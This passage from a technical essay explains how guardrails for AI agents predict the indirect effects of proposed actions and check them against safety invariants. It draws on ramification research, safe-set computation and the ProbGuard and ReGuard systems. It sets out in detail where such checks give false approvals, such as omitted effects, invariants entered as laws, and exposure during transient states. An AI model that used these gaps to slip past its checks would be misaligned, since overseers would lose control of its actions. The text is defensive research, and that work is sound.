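Ginsberg and Smith handle several possible worlds by keeping only the formulas that appear in all of them. After the television moves, the combined description records neither that the room is stuffy nor that it isn't. A program that treats missing facts as false would infer that the air is fresh and approve the move. A program that approves only if it can prove the invariant from the combined description would block it. This second program is safe because whatever follows from the shared formulas is true in all of the worlds. But Winslett warns that the method discards more than necessary, so less information remains after each action. A checker that used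 it for long could prove fewer and fewer invariants.

Requiring the invariant in every state can cause false alarms, because any unrealistic state can trigger one. Winslett's method produces some odd states. In another version of the living room, the television is on one duct, a bird cage is on the other, and a newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. When the robot puts the television on the floor, the method predicts six possible results. In three of them, the bird cage moves on its own to the duct that the television has just left.

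Winslett's remedy is to rank the changes, giving priority to keeping objects in place over keeping the ventilation unchanged. This leaves one result, in which only the television moves. But if the television is moved onto a free duct, the same ranking would keep the newspaper in place and predict only that the room becomes stuffy. Whether that is an improvement depends on the strength of the ventilation, which the constraints don't specify.

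### Why missing effects make a check too optimistic

All of these methods derive indirect effects from what a modeler wrote down. Thielscher remarks in a footnote that nobody can expect a program to derive an effect if its description of the domain contains no hint that the effect might exist. The storage-volume example had this kind of omission, a missing rule, and the check approved a harmful deletion. Such omissions make a check more likely to approve an action.

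Lin found an omission in a library of test problems for planning programs. In one problem, a monkey walks between locations and can carry a knife, a glass or a banana. The library's description of walking changes only the monkey's position, so whatever the monkey is carrying stays behind. A planning program using this description would conclude that the monkey can't get a banana from one location to another.

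Suppose a guardrail uses the library's description, and its invariant is that there is never a knife at location 1. The monkey is at location 2, holding the knife, and asks to walk to location 1. The model predicts that the monkey will be at location 1 and, by inertia, that the knife will still be at location 2. The check therefore passes, but the monkey carries the knife to location 1, violating the invariant.

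The same omission can also cause a false alarm, but only for a different kind of invariant. Suppose the banana must always be where the monkey is. The monkey picks up the banana and asks to walk. The model predicts that the monkey will leave and the banana will stay, so the check blocks a walk that would not have violated the invariant.

Suppose the invariant is true now, the checker's record of the current state is correct, and every effect its model predicts occurs, so that its only mistakes are omissions. If the model predicts no change to the facts in the invariant, inertia carries them all forward and the check passes, even if the action actually changes them. One omitted harmful effect is therefore enough for a false approval. For a false alarm, the model has to predict a change that breaks the invariant and also omit another change that would have repaired it. In the banana example,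 the model predicts that the monkey leaves, which breaks the invariant, but omits that the banana moves with it, which would have repaired it.

Models do omit repairs in practice. For example, a model might predict that shutting down a server will interrupt a service because nobody recorded that a second server takes over automatically. People are likely to notice this omission, because the guardrail refuses a reasonable request and somebody complains. When the model omits a harmful effect, the guardrail approves the action, and nobody has a reason to investigate until the damage is done. If modelers mostly fix the gaps that people complain about, the model will raise fewer false alarms but continue to miss harmful effects.

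A low rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that an effect model is complete. A model with no indirect effects would probably have very few false alarms, since it could block an action only for effects listed in the action's description.

A modeler who thinks only in terms of constraints can hardly avoid omitting some indirect effects. *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem* (Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré, 2002) gives the example of an electronic counter that goes up by one each time the output of a digital circuit changes from 0 to 1. No state constraint corresponds to this ordinary indirect effect, because the present state of the circuit doesn't determine the count. The modeler needs a rule about the change itself, which adds one to the current count whenever the output becomes 1. A system that locks an account after several failed logins works in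 much the same way, and a list of constraints on the account's state would not include that effect.

### What the calculation costs

A checker that followed McCain and Turner's definition literally would have to test every candidate, and with n fluents there are up to 2ⁿ of them. Writing out all the effects in advance can be just as impractical because, according to Ginsberg and Smith, the number of potential ramifications of an action grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain.

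Thielscher gives an example in which causal rules avoid this growth. One main switch is part of n circuits, each of which also has its own switch and light. To write every result of flipping the main switch directly into the action, a modeler needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions. With causal rules, the modeler needs only four per circuit. For twenty circuits, this is 80 rules instead of about two million laws, and flipping the main switch triggers at most twenty of them. To add another circuit, the modeler writes four more rules and doesn't change the existing ones.

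The saving depends on each constraint involving only a few facts. When one constraint connects many facts, generating causal rules from it can take exponentially many steps.

Another way to save time is to derive the indirect effects before the agent starts. Lin's system compiles the direct effects of each action and a set of causal rules into explicit rules that also cover indirect effects. It first writes an equation for each fluent. The fluent will be true after the action if the action or a causal rule makes it true, or if it was already true and nothing makes it false. Because the causal rules refer to the state after the action, which the checker is trying to predict, the system then solves the equations so that each fluent's next value depends only on the present state.

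For the monkey's walk from location 2 to location 1, the equation for the knife turns into

the knife will be at 1 if and only if the monkey has the knife now or the knife is at 1 now.

This corrects the omission in the library and gives a guardrail the precondition it needs. If the invariant is that no knife may be at location 1, the walk is safe exactly when the monkey doesn't have the knife and the knife isn't already there. Here a program derives such preconditions, which the rule writers in the previous section work out by hand, and it can do so for every action at once.

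In Lin's tests, a world of three toy blocks with 19 fluents and 18 possible actions took half a second to compile on a computer of the time. The monkey's world was only slightly larger, with 26 fluents and 27 actions, but took eight seconds. Computing effects that depend on circumstances, such as whether the monkey is holding the knife, took about 90% of that time. This step is coNP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every input. Many important indirect effects of an agent's actions also depend on circumstances, so a guardrail can't just skip this step.

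Lin's system also works with a fixed list of named objects. Lin proved that in some simple kinds of domain, results for a few objects hold for any number of them, so a rule about blocks 1 and 2 becomes a rule about any two blocks. The monkey's world isn't one of these domains. A company that creates new servers every day might therefore have to repeat the compilation often.

Compilation is easiest when the dependencies form layers, with each fact depending only on facts in lower layers. McIlraith's method handles such systems, including the power plant, by working upward from the bottom layer and substituting each result into the next. It doesn't apply if the dependencies are circular.

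Strass and Thielscher, in *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, use two interlocked gear wheels to illustrate the difficulty. If either wheel starts turning, it makes the other turn. When both wheels are still and the agent waits, a simple compilation allows a result in which both start turning, because each one's movement explains the other's. This result satisfies all the equations, even though nothing set the wheels in motion.

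McCain and Turner's test rejects this result. The candidate in which both wheels turn shares no facts with the present state, and waiting has no effects, so the test has no facts from which to derive that either wheel turns. The simple compilation goes wrong because it checks only that each effect has a cause. Van Belleghem and colleagues also require every effect to trace back to an action through a finite chain of causes.

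In a guardrail, the phantom results would cause false alarms. Two services that each stop whenever the other stops have the same structure as the gear wheels. A checker with a simple compilation would predict that both might stop after any action, including waiting. If the invariant were that the services must keep running, and the checker required it to hold in every successor state, it would block every action.

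Strass and Thielscher repair the compilation by finding every loop of facts that can cause one another. They add a condition that the facts in a loop keep their values unless the action or a rule from outside the loop triggers the loop. With this condition, the gear wheels stay still while the agent waits. But the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of facts, so a system with many mutual dependencies can still require too much computation to compile.

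## Laws of the world and rules for the agent

The constraints in the previous section describe how things work, such as when a light is on. A constraint can also come from somebody's wishes and still have the same logical form. Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, imagine an emperor who allows at most one yellow block at a time. McCain and Turner reduce the story to two blocks. The second block is yellow, the first is not, and a robot is about to paint the first one yellow. If Y1 and Y2 mean that the first and second blocks are yellow, the decree is

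¬(Y1 ∧ Y2)

The formula alone doesn't settle what the painting will do, because a modeler can mean three different things by it.

### One decree, three readings

A modeler might mean the decree as a law of the world. Two yellow blocks then can't exist together, and painting one of them has a further effect. As a causal rule, the law is

True ⇒ ¬(Y1 ∧ Y2)

The constraint's condition is always true, so a checker can always use the constraint. Once the first block is yellow, it follows that the second is not, so the model predicts that painting one block changes the color of the other.

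The modeler might instead mean a precondition, which makes the painting impossible:

(Y1 ∧ Y2) ⇒ False

This rule makes any state with two yellow blocks contradictory, but it doesn't cause either block to change color. Painting the first block therefore has no possible successor state, so the robot can't paint it.

Neither prediction describes what would happen in a real kingdom. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, argue that the painting should succeed and that the robot will then have broken the emperor's rule. On this reading, the decree is a rule for the agent that the world doesn't enforce, so it shouldn't be in the effect model.

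The table applies the test from the previous section, which accepts a candidate state only if the unchanged facts, the action's effect and the rules together imply exactly that state.

| Candidate | Decree as a law | Decree as a precondition | Decree not in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1, ¬Y2 | pass: ¬Y2 follows | fail: nothing implies ¬Y2 | fail: nothing implies ¬Y2 |
| Y1, Y2 | fail: contradiction | fail: contradiction | pass: Y2 carries over |

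A planning program can treat the forbidden painting as impossible without harm, because the program only has to avoid it. But a guardrail deals with an action that the agent has already proposed and that will run unless the guardrail stops it.

Thielscher, in *Reasoning About Actions*, observes that a constraint's form doesn't show whether it produces effects or preconditions, so the modeler has to specify which for each constraint. Baral (1995), in *Reasoning About Actions*, proposes a language for doing so. Database designers face the same choice. Suppose every order must belong to an existing customer, and someone deletes a customer who has orders. Depending on a setting, the database deletes the orders too or refuses to delete the customer. If the designer declared no constraint, the deletion succeeds and leaves orders without a customer.

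A single causal rule can also produce a change in one situation and prevent an action in another. In McCain and Turner's example, the rule is that not being alive causes not walking. When a walking person dies, the rule makes the person stop walking. But if an action is supposed to make a dead person walk, the rule leaves no successor state, because nothing in the model could bring the person back to life. If the rule is replaced with the ordinary constraint that whoever walks is alive, minimal change predicts that the action brings the person back to life.

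### An invariant inside the effect model

An invariant is a rule for the agent. If the storage system guaranteed that a backup was always available, the company wouldn't need a guardrail to protect it. The invariant therefore has to stay out of the effect model. Including it by mistake is easy, because a rule that everyone has followed looks like a law of the world. Every past record shows at least one available backup, so a program that learned constraints from those records would probably learn the invariant too.

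Suppose the company also has an older backup, C, on a failed disk, so that only B is available. The agent asks to delete volume V, which holds B. The modeler has correctly included the rule that deleting a volume makes its backups unavailable, but has also entered the invariant as a law:

True ⇒ (B is available ∨ C is available)

Deleting V makes B unavailable, so by this law C must be available. The model therefore predicts that the failed disk will recover at the moment V disappears. The invariant holds in the only successor state, and the guardrail approves the deletion. No invariant entered as a law can fail in any successor state, because every successor state must satisfy whatever the rules imply.

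Such a law can also lead to false conclusions about the present. In Kvarnström and Doherty's main example, several passengers try to board a plane, and nobody may bring a gun. Suppose we don't know whether one passenger, Dimiter, has a gun. If the model contains "no gun is ever on a plane" as a constraint and Dimiter boards, the model implies that he had no gun. Similarly, if B is the only backup and the company doesn't know where it is, a model with the invariant as a law could imply that B can't be on V, just because the agent is deleting V.

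What if the modeler enters the invariant as a precondition? Deleting V then has no successor state, so the invariant automatically "holds in all of them", as it did when the agent without a token tried to buy coffee. Herzig and Varzinczak (2018), in *Metatheory of actions*, use a logic that separates the two statements a checker needs here. [a]I means that I is true after every possible execution of action a, and ⟨a⟩⊤ means that a is possible at all. The check should therefore be

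allow a if and only if ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]I

so that an empty prediction counts as a denial. If the checker considers several possible present states, it has to apply this test to each one separately. Otherwise, the possibility that B is on V contributes no successor states, the possibility that B is elsewhere contributes a harmless one, and the combined set isn't empty.

Even with this test, it isn't safe to enter the invariant as a precondition. McCain and Turner proved that adding such a rule removes exactly the successor states that violate it. In the living room, for example, if "the room is never stuffy" is entered as a precondition, the only outcome left is the one in which the newspaper flies off its duct. Because a successor state remains and the air is fresh in it, the move passes the check even though it may make the room stuffy.

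False preconditions can also conflict with statements about what an agent is able to do. Two of Herzig and Varzinczak's example laws are that nobody can tease a dead turkey and that teasing the turkey is always possible. Together they imply that the turkey is never dead. A modeler could make the same mistake by writing that the storage system accepts every deletion request and that deleting the last backup is impossible. The model would then imply that no volume ever holds the last backup. Herzig and Varzinczak give algorithms for finding such hidden consequences, which can arise even when the model contains no contradiction.

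Kvarnström and Doherty have a better way to represent a rule for the agent. In their model, the action succeeds, but an extra fact, a "fault fluent", becomes true whenever a state breaks the rule. The model then predicts two possible outcomes for Dimiter. Either he boards without a gun and there is no fault, or he boards with a gun and the fault fluent becomes true. A guardrail that requires every successor state to be free of faults would stop him from boarding. The fault fluent doesn't distort the prediction, as long as no other rule depends on it.

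### Computing the result before testing it

Ginsberg and Smith had already proposed computing an action's result and then checking it against the constraint, but they used the check to determine whether the action was possible, not whether it was acceptable.

Their examples involve a robot that moves blocks. A block can't move to a place that another block occupies, so a modeler might begin with the precondition that the destination is empty. But if a rod joins blocks A and B like the ends of a dumbbell, and the robot moves A to B's place, B moves too and is no longer in the way. The precondition therefore needs an exception for connected blocks. If a third block, C, stands where B would have to go, the move fails, so the modeler needs another rule for obstacles to the connected block.

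These preconditions have to account for the indirect effects of the move, because those effects determine what will be in the way. More preconditions are needed as the number of possible indirect effects grows. Even without any rods, each of n blocks is blocked from the n − 1 places occupied by the others, which makes n(n − 1) obstacles to record.

Ginsberg and Smith's recipe replaces the list with a single constraint, that no two blocks are in the same place.

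1. Set aside the constraints that could block the action.
2. Compute the action's result, including its indirect effects, as if those constraints did not exist.
3. Test whether the result violates them. If it does, the action is impossible.

With the ordinary dumbbell, A ends up in B's old place and B one place further, so the constraint holds. If C is in the way, B and C end up in the same place, so the move fails. The recipe also works for a pulley that draws B toward A whenever A moves toward B. If the robot moves A halfway to B, both blocks arrive at the same point, even though it was empty at the start.

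Replacing "impossible" with "forbidden" in the third step turns this procedure into an invariant check. For an action that passes, the check adds almost no work beyond the prediction itself. Ginsberg and Smith's method already finds every proof that the action's consequence is false and removes a premise from each. Some of those proofs use the constraint that was set aside. If the removals needed for the other proofs also break these, the constraint still holds. When C is in the way, one proof survives, and it includes the fact that C occupies the place B needs. A guardrail could use the same method to show an agent which dependency blocks its action.

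When an action has several possible results, the recipe declares it impossible only if all of them violate the constraint, but an invariant check has to deny it if even one does. Suppose the pulley can break. Moving A halfway then leads either to two blocks at the same point or to a broken pulley, with B where it was. The recipe discards the first result and predicts the second. This is sensible for a law of physics, since two blocks can't share a place. But if the constraint is a rule that the agent can break, the recipe would be discarding a result that could happen.

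Testing actions one at a time can also miss a violation. Kvarnström and Doherty consider a kingdom with several painters and no yellow blocks. If two painters start painting different blocks yellow at the same moment, each action alone respects the decree, but together they break it. A guardrail for several agents therefore has to account for actions it has approved but that have not yet finished.

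### When a blocked action runs anyway

Ginsberg and Smith warn that a modeler can't tell from a constraint what happens if the robot attempts a blocked move. Block A might bump into block B and stop, push B aside, or damage one of the blocks. To find out, the modeler would need a more detailed description, for example in terms of forces.

A model that leaves an invariant out predicts the result directly, so this problem doesn't arise for invariants. But effect models also contain real preconditions. For example, a storage system might be unable to delete a volume properly while a program is using it. An attempt might fail cleanly or delete half the files.

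Kvarnström and Doherty compare theories of action and show that they make very different predictions about such attempts. The last column of the table shows whether a guardrail would approve the action if it took the prediction literally and checked that the invariant is true in every predicted state.

| Theory | Prediction for a blocked action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and Smith | nothing changes | allow, if the invariant is true now |
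| McCain and Turner | there is no resulting state | allow, unless an empty prediction counts as a denial |
| Lin and Reiter | the resulting state is undefined | block, because the invariant doesn't follow |
| McCarthy (1986) | facts the action would normally change can take any value | block, if one of those values would break the invariant |

Ginsberg and Smith's convention is the most dangerous one for a guardrail. It produces a state identical to the present one, so a test for empty predictions doesn't detect a failed precondition. The guardrail needs a separate signal for that failure and should deny the action when it gets one. If the action really is impossible, the agent loses nothing by the denial.

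### Repairing the state or refusing the action

The same choice between a law and a precondition arises in recent work on knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about things and their relationships. An ontology adds definitions and general statements, from which a program called a reasoner derives further facts. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) studies how actions change such a graph. In one of its examples, people are cleared to enter a lab if and only if they have training and a pass.

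Each action has rules that name the stated facts to delete and the facts to insert, much like Thielscher's basic rule in the first section. The reasoner works out the rest, so if an action takes away someone's pass, it no longer follows that the person is cleared, even though the rule doesn't mention clearance.

Sharafi and Shahbazi proved that this update accounts for all the indirect effects that the ontology implies, so nobody has to write a list of indirect effects or causal rules. If the new graph is consistent, a new fact can become derivable only if the action added a stated fact. A derived fact disappears only if every minimal set of stated facts that supported it has lost a member. For example, if a database counts as backed up when either of two copies exists, it stays backed up until both are gone.

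The theorem covers only what follows from the ontology, so an effect will still be missed if the definition it depends on is missing. The update can also fail as Ginsberg and Smith's method did with Aunt Agatha's television. If the graph states that backup B is on V or on W, deleting V adds the fact that B is not on V. The graph then implies that B is safe on W, even though B may have been on V.

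Five reasoners gave identical results on the benchmarks, but the incremental modes that Sharafi and Shahbazi could test, which update earlier results instead of starting over, answered some checks wrongly after facts were removed. Such a mode might be useful in a guardrail for its speed, but deletions are among the actions that a guardrail most needs to check correctly.

The theorem doesn't determine what to do when an action contradicts the ontology. Suppose two classes can't share members, and an action adds a member of the first to the second. Removing the old fact would restore consistency, and so would refusing the action. Sharafi and Shahbazi call this choice a "domain policy", because the ontology is equally compatible with both options. In the emperor's kingdom, the choice is between changing the second block's color and leaving the first one unpainted. Their system reports the contradiction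 and stops, so a modeler who wants the old fact deleted has to write that into the action's rule.

Stopping is also the right default for a guardrail, but the guardrail must check for contradictions before it tests the invariant. Contradictory facts imply every statement, including both that a backup is available and that none is. Sharafi and Shahbazi therefore never draw conclusions from an inconsistent graph. Such a graph is another kind of empty prediction, since no possible state fits it.

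A contradiction also doesn't show whether the agent was about to break a company rule or somebody had entered bad data. If the company keeps its invariants out of the ontology and tests them separately, the guardrail can identify a broken rule, and a contradiction means someone should check the data or the model.

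## Momentary effects, delayed effects and looking ahead

Minimal change and causal rules both compare the state before an action with the state after its effects have settled. This comparison can miss harm that occurs while the indirect effects are still unfolding, and harm that is several steps away but already unavoidable.

### A lamp that may flash

Thielscher gives an example with three switches, a relay, a lamp and a light detector. Four constraints describe the circuit:

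- The lamp is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are closed.
- The relay is on exactly when switches 1 and 3 are closed.
- If the relay is on, switch 2 is open, because the relay pulls it open.
- If the lamp is on, the detector is on. Once on, the detector stays on for good.

At the start, switch 1 is open, switches 2 and 3 are closed, and everything else is off. Closing switch 1 completes both the lamp's circuit and the relay's. The relay then pulls switch 2 open, so the lamp ends up off. But the lamp may flash first, and the detector may register the flash. We should therefore expect two possible results, which differ only in whether the detector is on.

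Minimal change allows only the result with the detector off, because the other result contains the same changes and one more. McCain and Turner's causal rules have the same problem. In their test, the result with the detector on shares only two facts with the starting state: switch 3 is closed and the lamp is off. Together with the closing of switch 1, these facts imply that the relay is on and switch 2 is open. Nothing implies that the detector is on, since the lamp is off both before and after the action, so the test rejects this result. A check of the invariant "the detector must stay off" would therefore approve closing switch 1.

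The same thing can happen in software. Suppose an agent asks to replace the access rules of a private folder. The storage system deletes the old rules and adds the new ones a second later, leaving the folder public by default in between. If a search engine copies a customer file during that second, the copy still exists after the folder is private again. A check that compares only the first and last states misses the exposure, because the folder is private in both.

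### Applying one effect at a time

Thielscher's method finds both results by applying indirect effects one after another, which is known as causal propagation. It uses statements of the form

ε causes ρ if Φ

where ε is the change that triggers the effect, ρ is the effect, and Φ is a condition that must be true at that moment. For example, closing switch 1 causes the lamp to come on if switch 2 is closed.

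The program keeps a record of the current facts, S, and a list of the changes so far, E. A statement applies if ε is in E, Φ is true in S, and ρ is not yet true. The program then makes ρ true in S and adds it to E. It continues until all the constraints are true, and it considers every order in which the statements can apply. One of these orders turns the detector on:

| Step | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
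| 1 | lamp comes on | switches 1 and 2 are closed |
| 2 | detector comes on | lamp is on |
| 3 | relay comes on | switches 1 and 3 are closed |
| 4 | switch 2 opens | relay is on |
| 5 | lamp goes off | switch 2 is open |

If the relay acts before the lamp lights, only steps 3 and 4 occur and the detector stays off. A check that requires the invariant to hold in every successor state would now block the agent from closing switch 1.

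The program needs the list of changes because the current facts don't always determine what happens next. In another of Thielscher's examples, a spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed. Closing either one leads to the same temporary state, with both closed. The list shows which switch has just closed, so the program opens the other one.

A guardrail could also use these calculations to test the invariant before the system settles. If the lamp must never come on, both final states are acceptable, but the state after step 1 is not. Some invariants should be less strict, since a company may not mind if a website is down for a second during a restart. Whoever writes an invariant has to decide whether it must hold at every moment or only once the system has settled.

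### Why the order matters

Causal propagation can also predict effects that can't occur. Thielscher imagines a bowl of soup on a table. If someone lifts only one side of the table, the soup spills and stains the tablecloth. If someone lifts both sides at once, the soup stays in the bowl. The model has two constraints:

- Each side of the table is either on the ground or in the air.
- If one side is in the air and the other is not, there is a stain.

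The direct effect of lifting both sides is that neither side is on the ground. The program must then infer that each side is in the air, one side at a time. After it has done this for the left side, the right side still counts as not in the air, which meets the condition for a stain. The program may therefore add a stain before it gets to the right side. In that case, it predicts a level table with a stained tablecloth.

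The tilted table existed only in the calculation. To avoid such errors, Thielscher distinguishes between steady and stabilizing constraints. A steady constraint holds at every instant, such as the one about the ground and the air. A stabilizing constraint can be false for a moment after an action. Soup takes a moment to spill, for example, and a room is still fresh just after someone blocks its last ventilation duct. The program then works in this order:

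1. Apply the direct effects of the action.
2. Apply the effects of steady constraints until all of these constraints are true.
3. If a stabilizing constraint is still false, apply one delayed effect and go back to step 2.

With this order, both sides of the table are in the air before the program considers a stain, so it predicts no stain. The circuit still has two possible results because all four of its constraints are stabilizing. If an invariant must hold at every moment, the guardrail should test it each time step 2 is complete, because a state that violates a steady constraint can't exist even for an instant.

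Methods that compare only the first and last states handle the soup bowl correctly but miss the detector in the circuit. Propagation in any order handles the circuit correctly but predicts a stain that never occurs in the soup bowl example. For a guardrail, missing the detector is worse because it leads to a false approval, while predicting the stain only causes a false alarm.

A modeler has to specify which constraints are steady, just as they specify effects and preconditions. Suppose a bank's records must show a payment in both accounts or in neither. If the database makes both changes in a single transaction, no other program can read one without the other, and the constraint is steady. If it writes them one after the other, the constraint is stabilizing, and another program may act on the incomplete record.

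Thielscher's method treats all delays as equal, so it can't determine whether the relay is quick enough to prevent the flash. A model with exact delays could determine this, but only if somebody knows what the delays are. Thielscher also suggests that a single state transition should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene. If a person could catch a falling chair before it hits the television, the broken television belongs to a later state.

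### When it is too late to stop

If there is time to intervene, a check also has to determine whether intervening will still work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it can't avoid it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the term "inevitable collision states" for situations like this.

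The safe set excludes them. It is the largest set K of states with two properties:

- The invariant is true in every state in K.
- For every state S in K, there is an action a such that Succ(S, a) is not empty and contains only states in K.

A check that looks ahead then follows the rule

allow a in S if and only if Succ(S, a) is not empty and every S′ in Succ(S, a) is in K.

In this invented example, a disk holds 100 GB and a job writes 8 GB to it at every step. An agent can send a stop command, but the job writes twice more before it stops. The invariant is that the job never needs more than 100 GB. This is true at 90 GB and will still be true after the next write, at 98 GB. But at 90 GB it is already too late to prevent a violation, because the two writes after a stop command would bring the total to 106 GB.

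To calculate the safe set, a program starts with all the states that satisfy the invariant. In each round, it removes every state where every action could lead outside the current set. The table shows the highest usage, in GB, that remains in the set after each round.

| Round | Job running | Stop sent, one write left | Job stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
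| 2 | 84 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Round 3 changes nothing, so the calculation is complete. While the job is running, stopping it works only if usage is at most 84 GB. Letting it run for one more step is safe only up to 76 GB, because usage must be no higher than 84 GB when the agent next has a chance to stop it.

A running job at 90 GB survives round 1, so a check that looks only one step ahead does not flag it. According to *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019), which studies systems without a choice of actions, stopping such a calculation after t rounds guarantees the constraint only for the next t steps. In some systems the calculation never finishes.

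The table needs its columns because 90 GB is safe if one write is left but not if the job is still running. A model that recorded only disk usage would treat these as the same state. More generally, *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) shows that a delay of δ steps amounts to choosing actions δ steps in advance, so a controller has to store the δ actions that have not yet taken effect. Simply adding all of these to the state makes the model grow exponentially with the delay. Late information also shrinks the margin. If the checker's disk reading were one step old, the agent would have to send the stop command by the time the reading reached 76 GB.

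### What a guardrail can do about it

The disk example raises two problems for a guardrail that only approves or refuses tool calls. The first is that the guardrail may not run when it is needed. Once the agent starts the job, the job keeps writing without any further tool calls, so no check takes place at 76 or 84 GB. The guardrail has to either monitor the disk and stop the job itself, or block any job that might need too much space.

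Refusing an action can also make things worse. At 98 GB, every action leads to a violation, even the stop command, because the next write still brings the total to 106 GB. A guardrail that blocks every action predicted to lead to a violation would therefore block the command that limits the damage. Outside the safe set, the guardrail needs a different rule, such as choosing the action with the smallest violation.

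The safe set also depends on which actions are available. If the guardrail could shut the job down instantly, every state up to 100 GB would be safe.

In a large system, computing the whole safe set is often impractical. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling machines. The survey describes a method that needs less computation, the predictive safety filter, which looks for one backup plan that leads to a small set of states already known to be safe. For the disk, the plan could be to send the stop command and wait. Before letting the job run for another step, the checker calculates whether this plan would still work afterwards. Checking only one plan can cause false alarms, since another plan might work.

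Fighter jets already use a backup maneuver in this way. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that the jet was about to crash, leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

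Such a system works only if its predictions are close to what the aircraft does. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model, and they recommend models that allow for several outcomes. For example, if the job might write up to 10 GB per step, the last safe point for stopping it drops from 84 to 80 GB. Such an allowance doesn't help if the model omits a second job that writes to the same disk.

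### ProbGuard

The safe set contains the states from which an agent can keep the invariant true. It doesn't show whether the agent will do so. A job at 60 GB is in the safe set even if the agent is never going to send the stop command. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate what an agent is likely to do, based on its past runs. (An earlier version of the system had the name Pro2Guard.)

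An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. In the main household example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs went from one state to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which every transition has a fixed probability. In one chain, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off has about a 17% chance (31/184) of moving next to the state where the stove is on.

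Let h(s) be the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For any other state, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe, 1 − h(s), falls below a threshold θ. For example, if that chance is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, ProbGuard can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning may lead the agent to turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen.

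The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 past runs of each task.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guardrail | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

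Halting the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent was a better compromise, though it relies on a sensible response.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, they report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run, so alarms at that setting don't help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms. The longest average warning in any scenario was then 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios the average was less than a second, which may be too late to brake.

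For an invariant check, the most important limitation of ProbGuard is that its chain doesn't include the agent's actions. It estimates the chance of staying safe from the current state alone, averaging over whatever the agent did in that state in past runs. The estimate is therefore the same whether the agent proposes to delete an empty volume or the last backup. ProbGuard can show that an agent is in a dangerous situation, but it can't identify which of two proposed actions would cause the harm.

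The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of answers. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail when effects are delayed or depend on history. Suppose the facts for the disk are "the job is running" and "usage is above 80 GB". The chain then assigns the same risk at 82 GB, when stopping the job still works, as at 90 GB, when it doesn't.

Learning from past runs can reveal dangers that nobody wrote a rule about. If deleting a volume destroyed a backup in some of those runs, the chain can reflect that danger, provided that one of the chosen facts is whether the backup is available. But the chain can learn this only after backups have been lost, preferably in a test environment. ProbGuard gives transitions it has never observed a small probability if the expert considers them possible, but this number is assumed and isn't evidence of how likely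 the harm is.

Thirty runs are also too few to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. With this method of counting, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee would cover only errors from too little data, not those from a poor choice of facts.

### Guardrails that learn from later outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that evaluates individual actions. ReGuard learns an approximation of the safe set and a recovery policy that chooses a safer action when the agent's own choice would leave that set.

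ReGuard starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(sₜ))

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the safe set. If the disk's margin is 100 minus the usage in GB, a state with a job running and 84 GB used has a value of 0. At 90 GB the value is −6, because even the best available action leads to 106 GB.

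ReGuard calculates this with a small language model rather than a list of rules. Pandya and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model in simulations, where it learned from what eventually happened after each action. ReGuard works with the model's internal representation of the text the agent reads, such as a web page or a description of the road.

A shopping task shows why later outcomes matter. An agent has a cart with seven items worth $469.89, a budget of $50, and time to remove only five items before checkout. Llama-3.1-8B, without a guardrail, removed items in this order:

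| Removed | Cart total | Lowest total possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal took out the cheapest item and made failure unavoidable by 99 cents, because no two of the remaining items cost less than $50 together. A check for progress would have missed this, since every removal lowered the total. ReGuard finished this task at $40.94. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without a guardrail, while the Llama models succeeded with four or five.

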